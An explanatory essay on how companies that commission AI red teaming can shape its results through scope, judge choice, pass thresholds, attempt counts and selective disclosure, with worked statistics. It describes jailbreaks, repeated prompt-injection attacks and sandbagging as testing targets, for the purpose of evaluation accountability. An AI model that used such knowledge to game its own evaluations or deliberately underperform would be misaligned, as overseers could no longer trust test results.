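# When the Tested Company Controls the Sensitivity of Its Own AI Safety Testing

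## How AI safety testing is bought, and which settings the client controls

AI safety testing checks whether an AI system can cause harm or break the rules its maker set for it. Companies do much of this testing themselves, but they also bring in outsiders, partly for skills they lack and partly because people give little weight to a company's claims about its own product. The client, or tested company, commissions the test of its own system or grants access for it. The tester is the outside firm, nonprofit or public body that carries out the test. An engagement is one agreed piece of testing work, from scoping to final report.

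A large part of this work is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully or break its rules. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes it as attacking a model with many prompts to see whether it produces harmful content. The term came from military war games by way of cybersecurity, and it is less precise when applied to chatbots, because someone first has to decide what counts as a successful attack, while everyone can agree that a hacker has broken into a server. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, participants from universities, government and companies acknowledged that red teaming had no best practices yet. Clients and testers therefore agree on what counts as a successful attack separately for each engagement.

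### Who buys the tests and who runs them

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models, get most of the attention as buyers of AI safety testing. They ask outsiders to test for severe dangers, such as models that help with biological weapons or hacking, or that deceive their overseers. Other buyers are businesses that deploy a chatbot or an agent (a model that can take actions, such as issuing a refund), often using a model someone else trained. Most people encounter AI through businesses like these, including banks, social media platforms and news organisations, as Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Snap, the company behind Snapchat, ran a hacking contest to have researchers look for what its AI safety lead called "our specific areas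 of concern", according to Security Informed.

Security vendors, research organisations and government institutes all test AI systems. HackerOne, known for paying independent hackers to report software bugs, now also sells AI red teaming, and its *AI Security & Safety* page names Anthropic as a customer. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, as Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). Gray Swan specialises in red teaming and picks its attackers from a network of more than 15,000 people. Among the research organisations, the nonprofit METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own; Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it; and the nonprofit Transluce studies how models behave. The main government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)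 and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits both with concrete improvements to its systems. A developer may use several testers for one model. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed developers, OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs as testers of the kind it had used for its o3 model.

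In commercial testing, the client chooses and pays the tester, an arrangement known as the client-pays model. Credit rating uses the same model, called issuer-pays because the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it. Arrangements vary more among research organisations. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI states that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier labs. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no fee for its current work inside OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

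A tester that refuses payment is less dependent on the client but still needs the client to grant access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that developers grant access voluntarily and that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side".

### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose a bank hires a red-teaming firm before launching a chatbot that answers customers' questions and can look up their accounts. HackerOne's customer guide, *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*, gives a timetable of about a week of scoping, 15 or 30 days of attacks, about a week to write the report, and then retests while the client fixes problems. The later steps look much the same in *AI security testing*, a guide from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, so the sequence is probably typical.

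The first step is scoping, which sets the harms, model versions, tools and time period that the engagement covers. HackerOne asks clients to list the models and services that testers may attack, and any forbidden areas or techniques. The bank might leave out the account look-up, perhaps because a different team owns it, and the engagement would then cover only the chatbot's conversation, not its access to accounts. CSET found that most red-teaming exercises look at a single model in isolation, even though many of the harms people worry about arise from the system around the model. For a frontier developer, the version matters as much as the tools. Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before public release, and so had no chance of catching problems that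 began during training or internal use.

The tester then needs access. HackerOne recommends that the client supply test accounts, system diagrams and a description of known safeguards, because testers who have to work these things out themselves have less time to attack. Testers of a frontier model can ask for more. By default, OpenAI gives testers the model it plans to release. When it considers the question important enough, it gives them versions that answer any request, however harmful, or access to the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Chain-of-thought access helped testers look for sandbagging, in which a model realises it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Sandbagging might not show in the answers alone. The amount of access also matters. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now got days with a model instead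 of weeks, and testers often had to share a single connection with a usage cap.

Embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access to internal models, records or staff, gives testers the deepest access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is still unclear how deep the access goes in practice. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had described such assessments as giving outsiders "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its own six-week pilot is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves each outside staff member and decides on each request for further access.

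Testers' freedom to choose their attacks varies widely. HackerOne urges clients to let researchers improvise. At Zeo, a small consultancy, the client's security lead approves the attack paths beforehand, and testers stop where the agreed rules tell them to, "even if further exploration appears possible". Client and tester can also share control. When the UK AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, its experts devised their own universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets a model past its safeguards on many different requests, but they tried it on malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which describes this case, also recommends that every report give the number of attempts and the computing budget, since both can change the result. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, complained to Curi that many evaluations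 don't measure how much a model's responses to prompts vary.

A judge, which may be a person, a rule or an AI model, then decides whether each response counts as a failure. If a tester gets the bank's chatbot to say that index funds tend to suit people his age, the judge has to decide whether that is forbidden investment advice or small talk. HackerOne has one of its own specialists help the client with such subjective cases. For safety issues, it suggests that clients define "flags", specific outputs that count as a hit, such as an image containing blood. That flag would suit a children's app but not a tool that teaches surgery. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, so a more lenient judge lowers the rate even if the chatbot stays the same.

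A pass threshold determines whether a given rate of successful attacks counts as a pass or a failure. If 6 attacks in 200 succeed, the bank passes at a threshold of 5 per cent and fails at 1 per cent. Vendors often grade the severity of faults as well. In HackerOne's sample table, a chatbot that leaks harmless details of its own instructions has a "low" fault, while one that lets an attacker change another user's password has a "critical" one. Zeo agrees its thresholds with the client before testing starts, which prevents anyone from changing them after seeing the results. But the client appoints the person who makes the final decision on the severity of every finding.

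The client usually reads the draft report before any outsider does, and on a private commercial job no outsider may ever read it. The client then decides which findings to fix and which to leave unfixed. HackerOne warns that many safety problems require a fix as broad as retraining the model. Zeo retests by running the same authorised attacks again, which can show that the client has fixed a particular vulnerability but not whether a reworded attack would succeed.

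The last step, publication, is optional for most deployers. OpenAI publishes summaries of outside tests in its system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, and it reviews and approves what testers publish themselves. Under principles OpenAI proposed in September 2026, developers would get time to fix problems testers found before publication and could request redactions (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

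### Four groups of client decisions

All these choices fall into four groups: scope, sensitivity, choice of tester, and disclosure. Sensitivity is the probability that a test flags a failure the system has, written P(flag | failure). The table sorts the choices into these groups and gives one from each that would help the bank get a favourable result.

| Group | What the client can decide | A lenient choice for the bank |
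|---|---|---|
| Scope | Harms, model versions, tools, time period | Leave out the account look-up |
| Sensitivity | Depth of access, permitted attacks, number of attempts, judge, pass threshold | Count a leak only if the chatbot reveals a full account number |
| Choice of tester | Which organisation, which of its staff, whether to hire it again | Try three firms and keep the mildest |
| Disclosure | Who sees the findings, when, and with what removed | Publish the pass and file the failure |

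A lenient configuration is a set of test choices that makes a pass more likely without making the system safer. The term does not imply bad intent, since a bank with a small budget and a launch date can choose such a configuration without meaning to make the test easier.

The distinction between scope and sensitivity is somewhat artificial, since a test has no chance of flagging a fault in a component that nobody attacked. It is still useful because an outsider can often find the scope on the first page of a report, while lenient grading or a small number of attempts is much harder to spot.

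A client that chooses its tester can engage in evaluation shopping, which means trying or comparing several testers, tests or settings and using the one that gives the most favourable result. The choice matters even without shopping, because uninvited testers can't easily test what the chosen one doesn't. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers who test its models, and found that company policies often discourage them. Invited testers are few and close to the industry, and staff move between the two. Some White House officials and AI executives told Curi that the existing groups are too closely tied to the top companies, while company and safety officials replied that former lab employees are well suited to the work. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter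 from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, proposes that embedded testers have no other significant business with frontier developers and take no reward that depends on their findings.

A client can practise selective disclosure, publishing favourable results and withholding others, without the tester's cooperation. The published results can then be misleading even if the tester ran every test honestly.

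### Why clients have a say at all

It makes sense for clients to control some settings, because they know their product's use and intended audience better than the tester does. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne says the protections that matter depend on both. A bank needs to keep its chatbot from revealing a customer's balance to a stranger, but has little reason to block a frank conversation about how much a customer spends on wine. A children's tutor has no balances to leak, but its makers have to worry about a nine-year-old asking it about drinking games.

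The client's knowledge can also make a test harsher. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when its harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory, condensed earlier material as the task grew longer. A tester who didn't know this would have underestimated the danger. OpenAI now gives outside evaluators guidance on how to draw out its models' strongest performance, which a ban on all contact between client and tester would prevent.

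Companies most readily cite security as their reason for controlling test settings, and much of that argument is sound. If a public report describes a universal jailbreak, any reader can use it until the company fixes the flaw. CSET, which wants more openness, accepts that companies have understandable reasons to keep testing details private, such as protecting proprietary data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are themselves clients, argues that testers should receive only the minimum information they need and should first show that they can protect it. Testers do make mistakes. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the security firm Irregular had misconfigured a test environment that was meant to be isolated, and that the models in it could reach the public internet. The incident supports requiring careful test environments, and the client may well be the right party to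 insist on them, but it is a weaker argument for letting the client set the pass threshold or edit the findings.

Cost is another reason. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained copies to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. Few outsiders have the infrastructure for this, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work, and it changed the process in response to their comments. The arrangement seems reasonable, but the Frontier Model Forum itself acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch mistakes in how the developer ran the test.

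### Finding faults and persuading outsiders

Whether client control does any damage depends mostly on what the test is for. In diagnostic testing, a company wants a harsh test because it is looking for faults in its own product to fix. Recommended payments reflect this. For a system that has already been tested thoroughly, HackerOne recommends paying researchers $7,000 to $10,000 for each critical finding and $100 to $500 for a minor one, with bonuses for new kinds of attack. A client that pays for testing on these terms wastes its own money if it picks a weak judge.

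Public-assurance testing is used to persuade outsiders, such as customers, investors or a regulator, that a system is safe enough. In this setting, a pass is valuable in itself, and the client knows far more than these outsiders about how it got the pass. A lenient configuration no longer hurts the client that chose it, at least not right away.

Vendors sell tests both to find weaknesses and to reassure outsiders, sometimes on the same page. Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* offers model builders an attack by human experts that it says automated tests can't match, and offers start-ups "credible third-party validation" for their boards and customers. Wallarm's *Red Team*, the documentation for its paid test, lists among the test's uses checking whether the client's own detection rules work and providing a document for an EU AI Act evidence file. Selling tests for both purposes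 isn't improper, but settings chosen for one can easily carry over to the other. For example, a bank that has just rebuilt its chatbot's login dialogue may sensibly tell testers to attack only that. Six months later, its sales team may tell corporate customers that independent experts red-teamed the chatbot.

A working attack proves a weakness, whoever chose the settings, but a pass proves much less. CSET makes this point about red teaming in general, and adds that people often treat the result as a guarantee anyway. A pass should be more reassuring when the test is more sensitive. Suppose that half of all chatbots have a certain flaw and that the test never raises a false alarm. After a pass on a test with a sensitivity of 0.9, the chance of the flaw falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. With a sensitivity of 0.3, it falls only to about 41 per cent. The client may have a fair idea which of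 these tests it bought, but its customers see the word "passed" in both cases.

Some engagements serve both purposes, and the embedded pilots are the clearest example. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will get a version that leaves out results on models OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove confidential material from it. Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

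## How thresholds, judges and attempt counts change a test result

Whoever runs red-teaming software can change most of its default settings in a line or two of code. One example is Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, whose documentation explains what each setting does. Its red-teaming software attacks an agent in conversation, then passes the transcript to an AI judge, which gives a score from 0 to 1 for how far the attack got.

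Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* gives four anchor points for that scale. A score of 0 means the agent refused and leaked nothing useful. At 0.3, the agent engaged with the attack or leaked something helpful, but did not commit the violation the attacker wanted. At 0.7, it produced the forbidden content with minor hedging, and at 1.0 it carried out the attack from start to finish, including any actions the attacker wanted.

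By default, Strands Agents counts any attack that scores 0.3 or more as a breach, its term for a successful attack, so partial leaks are included. It describes this threshold as deliberately conservative because it reveals near-misses, and advises users to raise it to 0.7 if they want to count only substantial compromise. The right threshold depends on the purpose of the test. A bank looking for weak points in its chatbot wants to see near-misses, but if it is deciding what to fix before an imminent launch, it may care only about substantial compromise.

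### One hundred attacks and three success rates

Suppose the bank runs 100 attacks, and the judge scores 70 of them at 0, 18 at 0.3, 8 at 0.7 and 4 at 1.0. With the default threshold, 30 attacks count as successful, so the attack success rate is 30 per cent. For the same 100 chatbot answers, the rate is 12 per cent at a threshold of 0.7 and 4 per cent if the bank counts only complete compromise.

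Strands applies its threshold to each attack separately. To judge the whole chatbot, the bank also needs a limit on the attack success rate. With a limit of 5 per cent, the chatbot fails at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 and passes at 1.0. With a limit of 15 per cent, it also passes at 0.7. Strands' own reports are stricter than either limit and show an overall pass only if no attack succeeds.

The choice of attacks has just as large an effect. Strands Agents' *Reading the report* contains a sample run with three test cases and two automated attack methods, Crescendo and GOAT. Crescendo begins with harmless conversation and escalates, while GOAT has an AI attacker pick from seven techniques at every turn. Four of the six attacks succeeded, a rate of 66.7 per cent. One of those four scored exactly 0.30, so a slightly higher threshold would have lowered the rate to 50 per cent. GOAT succeeded in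 all three cases and Crescendo in only one, so running only Crescendo would have given a rate of 33 per cent, and running only GOAT would have given 100 per cent. Strands also counts a case as breached if either method breaches it, and by that count the agent failed every case.

Users can replace the judge model, rewrite its instructions, or change how long an attack may go on (by default, Crescendo gets up to ten turns and GOAT up to five). Strands Agents warns that scores may shift between versions and that users should treat the absolute numbers as directional. That advice is more useful to an engineer comparing two builds than to a customer of the bank who sees a single percentage in a brochure.

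Results also vary with how a test counts attacks that end in an error. In Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Custom Prompt Sets Report*, which documents a commercial testing product, the success rate covers only attacks that received a valid response. Strands similarly leaves out an attack if the agent crashed, no judge could score the conversation, or the AI attacker refused to play its part before it had breached anything. The rule makes sense because a crashed attack doesn't show whether the defences would have held. If crashes are spread evenly over easy and hard attacks, leaving them out barely changes the rate.

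Errors may not be spread evenly across attacks. Suppose that six of the bank's 12 serious attacks had made the account look-up time out before the judge could score them. At a threshold of 0.7, the bank would then report 6 successes in 94 valid attacks, or 6.4 per cent, instead of 12 per cent. Strands prints the number of errors next to the rate, so a reader of the full report could notice them. However, its code always sets the field named "passed" to true for an attack that ended in an error. Anyone who counts passes from that field will therefore include errors, and Strands Agents tells users to read a different field.

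### What more attempts do to the rate

A chatbot doesn't always give the same answer to the same request, so an attack that fails once may work on a later try. If each attempt has a chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 2 per cent, this is about 18 per cent over ten attempts and 87 per cent over a hundred. A tester with time for only one attempt per request would report a success rate of about 2 per cent, but an attacker using a simple script to make a hundred attempts would usually succeed.

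The formula depends heavily on the attempts being independent. On a second system, 2 per cent of requests might always work and the other 98 per cent never. Its success rate would also be 2 per cent on a single attempt, but it would still be 2 per cent after a hundred. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish the two systems.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives success rates for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8 per cent for a single attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6 per cent within ten attempts, so some of the attacks evidently kept failing however often the testers repeated them. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts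 was 57.1 per cent, and in a restricted coding environment it was zero. Anthropic published all of these figures, but a company could truthfully have quoted only the zero.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports such a reversal on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, where some attacks gained more from repetition than others. The paper argues that the success rate after many attempts is the better guide to real risk, because attackers can automate attempts and run them in parallel, but acknowledges that measuring this rate directly is often too expensive.

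### When two success rates can be compared

Clients often want to compare a success rate with that of an earlier version or a competitor's product. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, asked when such comparisons mean anything. The authors, who all work at Microsoft, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of something nobody can observe directly, namely the probability that an attack succeeds under stated circumstances. A threat model states those circumstances. It has three parts:

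- the criteria that define a successful attack;
- the range of harmful goals that attackers might have, and how common each is;
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge of the system.

The judge is a practical substitute for the success criterion. The bank's criterion might be its policy on revealing account details, as a careful compliance officer would apply it. The judge is the AI model that reads the transcripts in the officer's place. Aggregation is a further choice, about how to combine the results of individual attempts into one rate. The bank could count a request as successful if any of 50 attempts works, or only if the first one does.

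Two success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a comparison that fails this condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that adding patients would not fix. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measure its underlying probability. This condition fails if, for example, the judge makes many mistakes or the supposedly harmful requests are harmless.

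Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who attacked Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The study's method varied the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each next word, and succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 31 per cent for a rival attack, GCG. But Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses per request for their own method, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For GCG, they drew one response per request. A request that works only 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so much of the gap could have come from the difference in the number of attempts.

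Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 responses to each request under each setting. When they counted single responses, the success rate stayed near 20 per cent under every setting except the highest temperatures. (Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.) When they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 responses was harmful, the rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to work, but more went from practically no chance of working to a small one, and the average hardly changed. Over 49 tries, though, small chances across many requests add up, for the same reason that the two systems with a 2 per cent rate produced different results after a hundred attempts.

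They also tested the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack technique, giving it 160 unaltered requests from a study by Chu and colleagues 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. Chu and colleagues had reported 31 per cent for the same model with one try per request, and 88 per cent for the best of 17 attack techniques with about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeating the unaltered requests seems to have worked nearly as well as the best technique.

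Most of these examples show how a generous count produces a high success rate, which makes the people who invent attacks look good. A client that wants to reassure its customers benefits from a low rate and can make the opposite choices. If a developer tests its old model with 50 tries per request and its new model with one, the success rate will probably fall even if the models are identical. Promptfoo, a company that sells testing tools, estimates in *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* that the choice of attempts, success criteria and requests can shift the rate by 50 percentage points or more.

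The choice of requests can also change the result. Chu and colleagues listed ten requests as political activities that break OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against the policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Many only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails, and didn't ask it to do so. Harmless requests like these raise the success rate because a well-behaved model answers them, while crude requests that any model refuses lower it. If the bank added 100 crude requests to its original 100 attacks, its success rate at a threshold of 0.7 would drop from 12 to 6 per cent.

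According to the same paper, none of this applies to red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how common it is.

### The same answers under different judges

Suppose the requests, the attempts and the threshold are all fixed. The success rate still depends on the judge's mistakes. If α is the true rate, the rate a test reports will on average be

reported rate = (hit rate × α) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − α)),

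where the hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true rate of 50 per cent, with a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each. The judge nevertheless reports 46 per cent for one system and 60 per cent for the other. These figures imply that it recognises 76 per cent of real successes on the first system, with a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent, and 90 per cent on the second, with a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent. A vendor that advertised its judge as "80 per cent accurate" would be telling the truth about both.

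The choice of judge can change which of two models appears safer. In an experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a judge that followed fixed rules gave an attack success rate of 24 per cent against Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, isolated the effect of the choice of judge by giving eight judges from published research the same responses. They used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and attacked two open models with GCG, which produced 1,040 responses. The first author labelled every response by hand and found 48 real successes. The table shows the results for five of the judges. The verdicts apply an invented limit of 5 per cent to the rates for Llama 3, and the last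 two columns cover both models.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 3 | Verdict at a 5% limit | Real successes missed, of 48 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 5.8% | Fail | 3 | 20 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.3% | Fail | 7 | 27 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 4.6% | Pass | 9 | 8 |
| HarmBench classifier | 1.9% | Pass | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.7% | Fail | 35 | 45 |

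At the 5 per cent limit, three of the eight judges would pass Llama 3 and five would fail it. The rate is exactly 5 per cent according to the human labels, so whether Llama 3 passes on those labels depends on whether the limit means "up to" or "below" 5 per cent.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 real successes on Llama 3, and 14 of those responded to requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. Other disagreements look like errors. OpenAI Moderation, a filter that reads the response without the request, raised 34 false alarms on Llama 3. Of these, 32 appear to have been refusals that it flagged for mentioning what the model had declined to help with, mostly bombs or other weapons.

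Wan and colleagues also varied the threshold on a judge that scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only the top score, as some published studies do, gave 1.3 per cent. With another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6 and 6.2 per cent across thresholds because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 10. The threshold therefore matters much more with some judges than with others, and a client can't tell which kind it has without looking at the scores. The study used small, older models and one person's labels, which Wan and colleagues treat as a reference point and not as the truth, but the spread between judges doesn't depend on those labels.

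Gao (2026) notes in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that almost every paper on jailbreaks reports a success rate from an automated judge, but researchers rarely test the judge itself. A client choosing among several testers may also be choosing among judges, knowingly or not.

### How much a clean result proves

The tests so far have found at least some failures. Clients would much rather publish a clean sheet, a test in which no attack succeeded. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean sheet should reassure anyone. Kaur calls this limit the evidential ceiling: the largest factor by which one test result, on a given testing budget, can shift the odds that a system is too risky rather than acceptable.

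The calculation compares two hypotheses. If the system is too risky, each trial produces a recorded failure with probability q1, and if it is acceptable, with the lower probability q0. A risky system gets through n independent trials without a recorded failure with probability (1 − q1)^n, and an acceptable one with probability (1 − q0)^n. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

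[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

If the ratio is close to 1, a risky system is about as likely to produce a clean result as an acceptable one, so a clean result is little evidence of which kind the tester had. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds that the system is too risky.

Suppose a test has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and a risky system fails on 1 per cent of them while an acceptable one fails on 0.5 per cent. The risky system has about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing no failures, and the acceptable one about 7.4 per cent. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.073, or 3.8 bits. Someone who initially thought the two systems equally likely should, after seeing no failures, put the chance that the system is too risky at about 7 per cent. This is substantial evidence from a test of modest size, and Kaur uses it to argue against critics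 who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless.

Now suppose the client picks a judge that recognises only one failure in ten. Both systems behave as before, but q1 and q0, the rates at which the test records failures, fall to 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. The risky system's chance of a clean sheet rises from about 0.5 to 59 per cent, so the test's sensitivity to that system drops from over 99 to 41 per cent. The acceptable system's chance of a clean sheet rises to 77 per cent. A clean sheet now carries 0.4 bits, and the person who started at even odds should still put the chance of excessive risk at about 44 per cent. Choosing this judge weakens the clean sheet about as much as discarding nine-tenths of the prompts would, but the report can still truthfully read "520 prompts, no failures".

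The usual confidence calculation doesn't account for failures that the judge misses. With no failures recorded in 520 independent trials, it gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.57 per cent. But that bound applies only to failures the judge detects. If the judge detects one in ten, the bound on the real failure rate is ten times higher, at 5.7 per cent.

A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety when failures are rare. To keep the chance of missing a failure below 5 per cent, a tester needs 299 prompts if the system fails once in a hundred prompts and 2,995 if it fails once in a thousand. If it fails once in 100,000, a test with 100,000 prompts still has a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing. Kaur concludes that no passive benchmark of feasible size can provide the evidence needed for rare and catastrophic harms, and that developers should rely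 on other kinds of evidence. If the set of prompts is fixed, the remaining way to make a rare failure easier to find is to use a judge that recognises more of the failures.

When failures are common, a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one, which partly qualifies the rule that one working attack proves more than a pass. If a risky system fails on 1 per cent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5 per cent, a result with no failures in 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as many bits of evidence as a result with exactly one. Even the single failure favours the acceptable system, because a risky one would have produced about five. If the risky system's rate is below roughly 1 in 750, and the acceptable system's is still half that, one failure is stronger evidence than no failures. One reproducible example proves that a system can produce a particular harmful output,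 but no number of clean results can rule it out.

Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial than a list of prompts. Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that would break a risky system 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. A single failure of that campaign provides 3.2 bits of evidence, nearly as much as the 520 prompts with a perfect judge. If a campaign would break both kinds of system 90 per cent of the time, its failure provides no evidence, because it is equally likely either way. To estimate how often a procedure breaks risky systems, a tester can try it on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

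All of these figures assume independent trials, but real trials are often related. Testers tend to write prompts in families by paraphrasing a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the rest. With ten prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. With 25 to a family, the equivalent is about 153. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial, and counting the messages as a hundred trials would be the easiest way to misuse the formula in the tester's favour.

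Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that Anthropic hired an outside firm to try prompt injection on an automatic mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported a success rate of 0.00 per cent. If all 720 runs were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4 per cent. If the ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, there were only 72 trials and the bound is about 4 per cent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts. Neither bound applied to his attack, because the firm had not sampled from attacks of that kind. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate for others, unless there is reason to think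 the two sets are alike.

### Missed failures and false alarms

A lower threshold or a more suspicious judge raises more false alarms, so the strictest settings are not always the best choice. Suppose two of the bank's employees read all 100 transcripts from the earlier example and agree that 14 show real failures. Those 14 include all 4 of the attacks that scored 1.0 and 7 of the 8 that scored 0.7, but only 3 of the 18 that scored 0.3. In most of those 18, the chatbot talked about account security in general and revealed nothing.

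| Threshold | Attack success rate | Real failures missed | False alarms | Transcripts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0 | 16 | 84 of 100 |
| 0.7 | 12% | 3 | 1 | 96 of 100 |
| 1.0 | 4% | 10 | 0 | 90 of 100 |

The most sensitive setting is the least accurate here, producing a measured success rate more than double the true rate of 14 per cent. The bank could honestly argue for raising the threshold to 0.7, but it would have a much weaker case for 1.0, which misses most of the real failures.

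False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, as successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless responses, a request that never produces anything harmful still has a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag in a hundred attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents this effect using 6,642 human-labelled responses. One of the attacks it covers, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the automated judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. A client may therefore be right to complain that a tester's alarming number comes from a bad judge.

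Moving the threshold helps only if the judge tends to score harmful responses higher than harmless ones. The same study tested this for one judge, JailJudge, on responses from Llama 3.1 8B. Given one harmful and one harmless response, JailJudge scored the harmful one higher 48 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on the attack, while chance would give 50. No threshold can reliably separate harmful from harmless responses with scores like these. The result probably understates how well judges work in general, because the researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. That removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. It also means the study can't show how many real failures the flagging judge missed.

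The best setting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. At a threshold of 0.3, the bank has 16 false alarms to read through. At 0.7, it has one false alarm and 3 missed failures. The two settings are equally good if a missed failure is five times as bad as a false alarm. If it is worse than that, the bank should keep the default of 0.3 despite its lower accuracy. Kaur applies the same reasoning to clean results. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds. It should want at least 915 clean prompts when the two failure rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, and about ten times as many when both rates are a tenth as high.

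The bank and its customers are unlikely to agree on how serious false alarms and missed failures are. A false alarm takes bank staff an afternoon and may delay the launch. If a missed failure reveals someone's account details, much of the harm falls on that customer, who had no say in the threshold.

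## Economic models of testers paid by the companies they test

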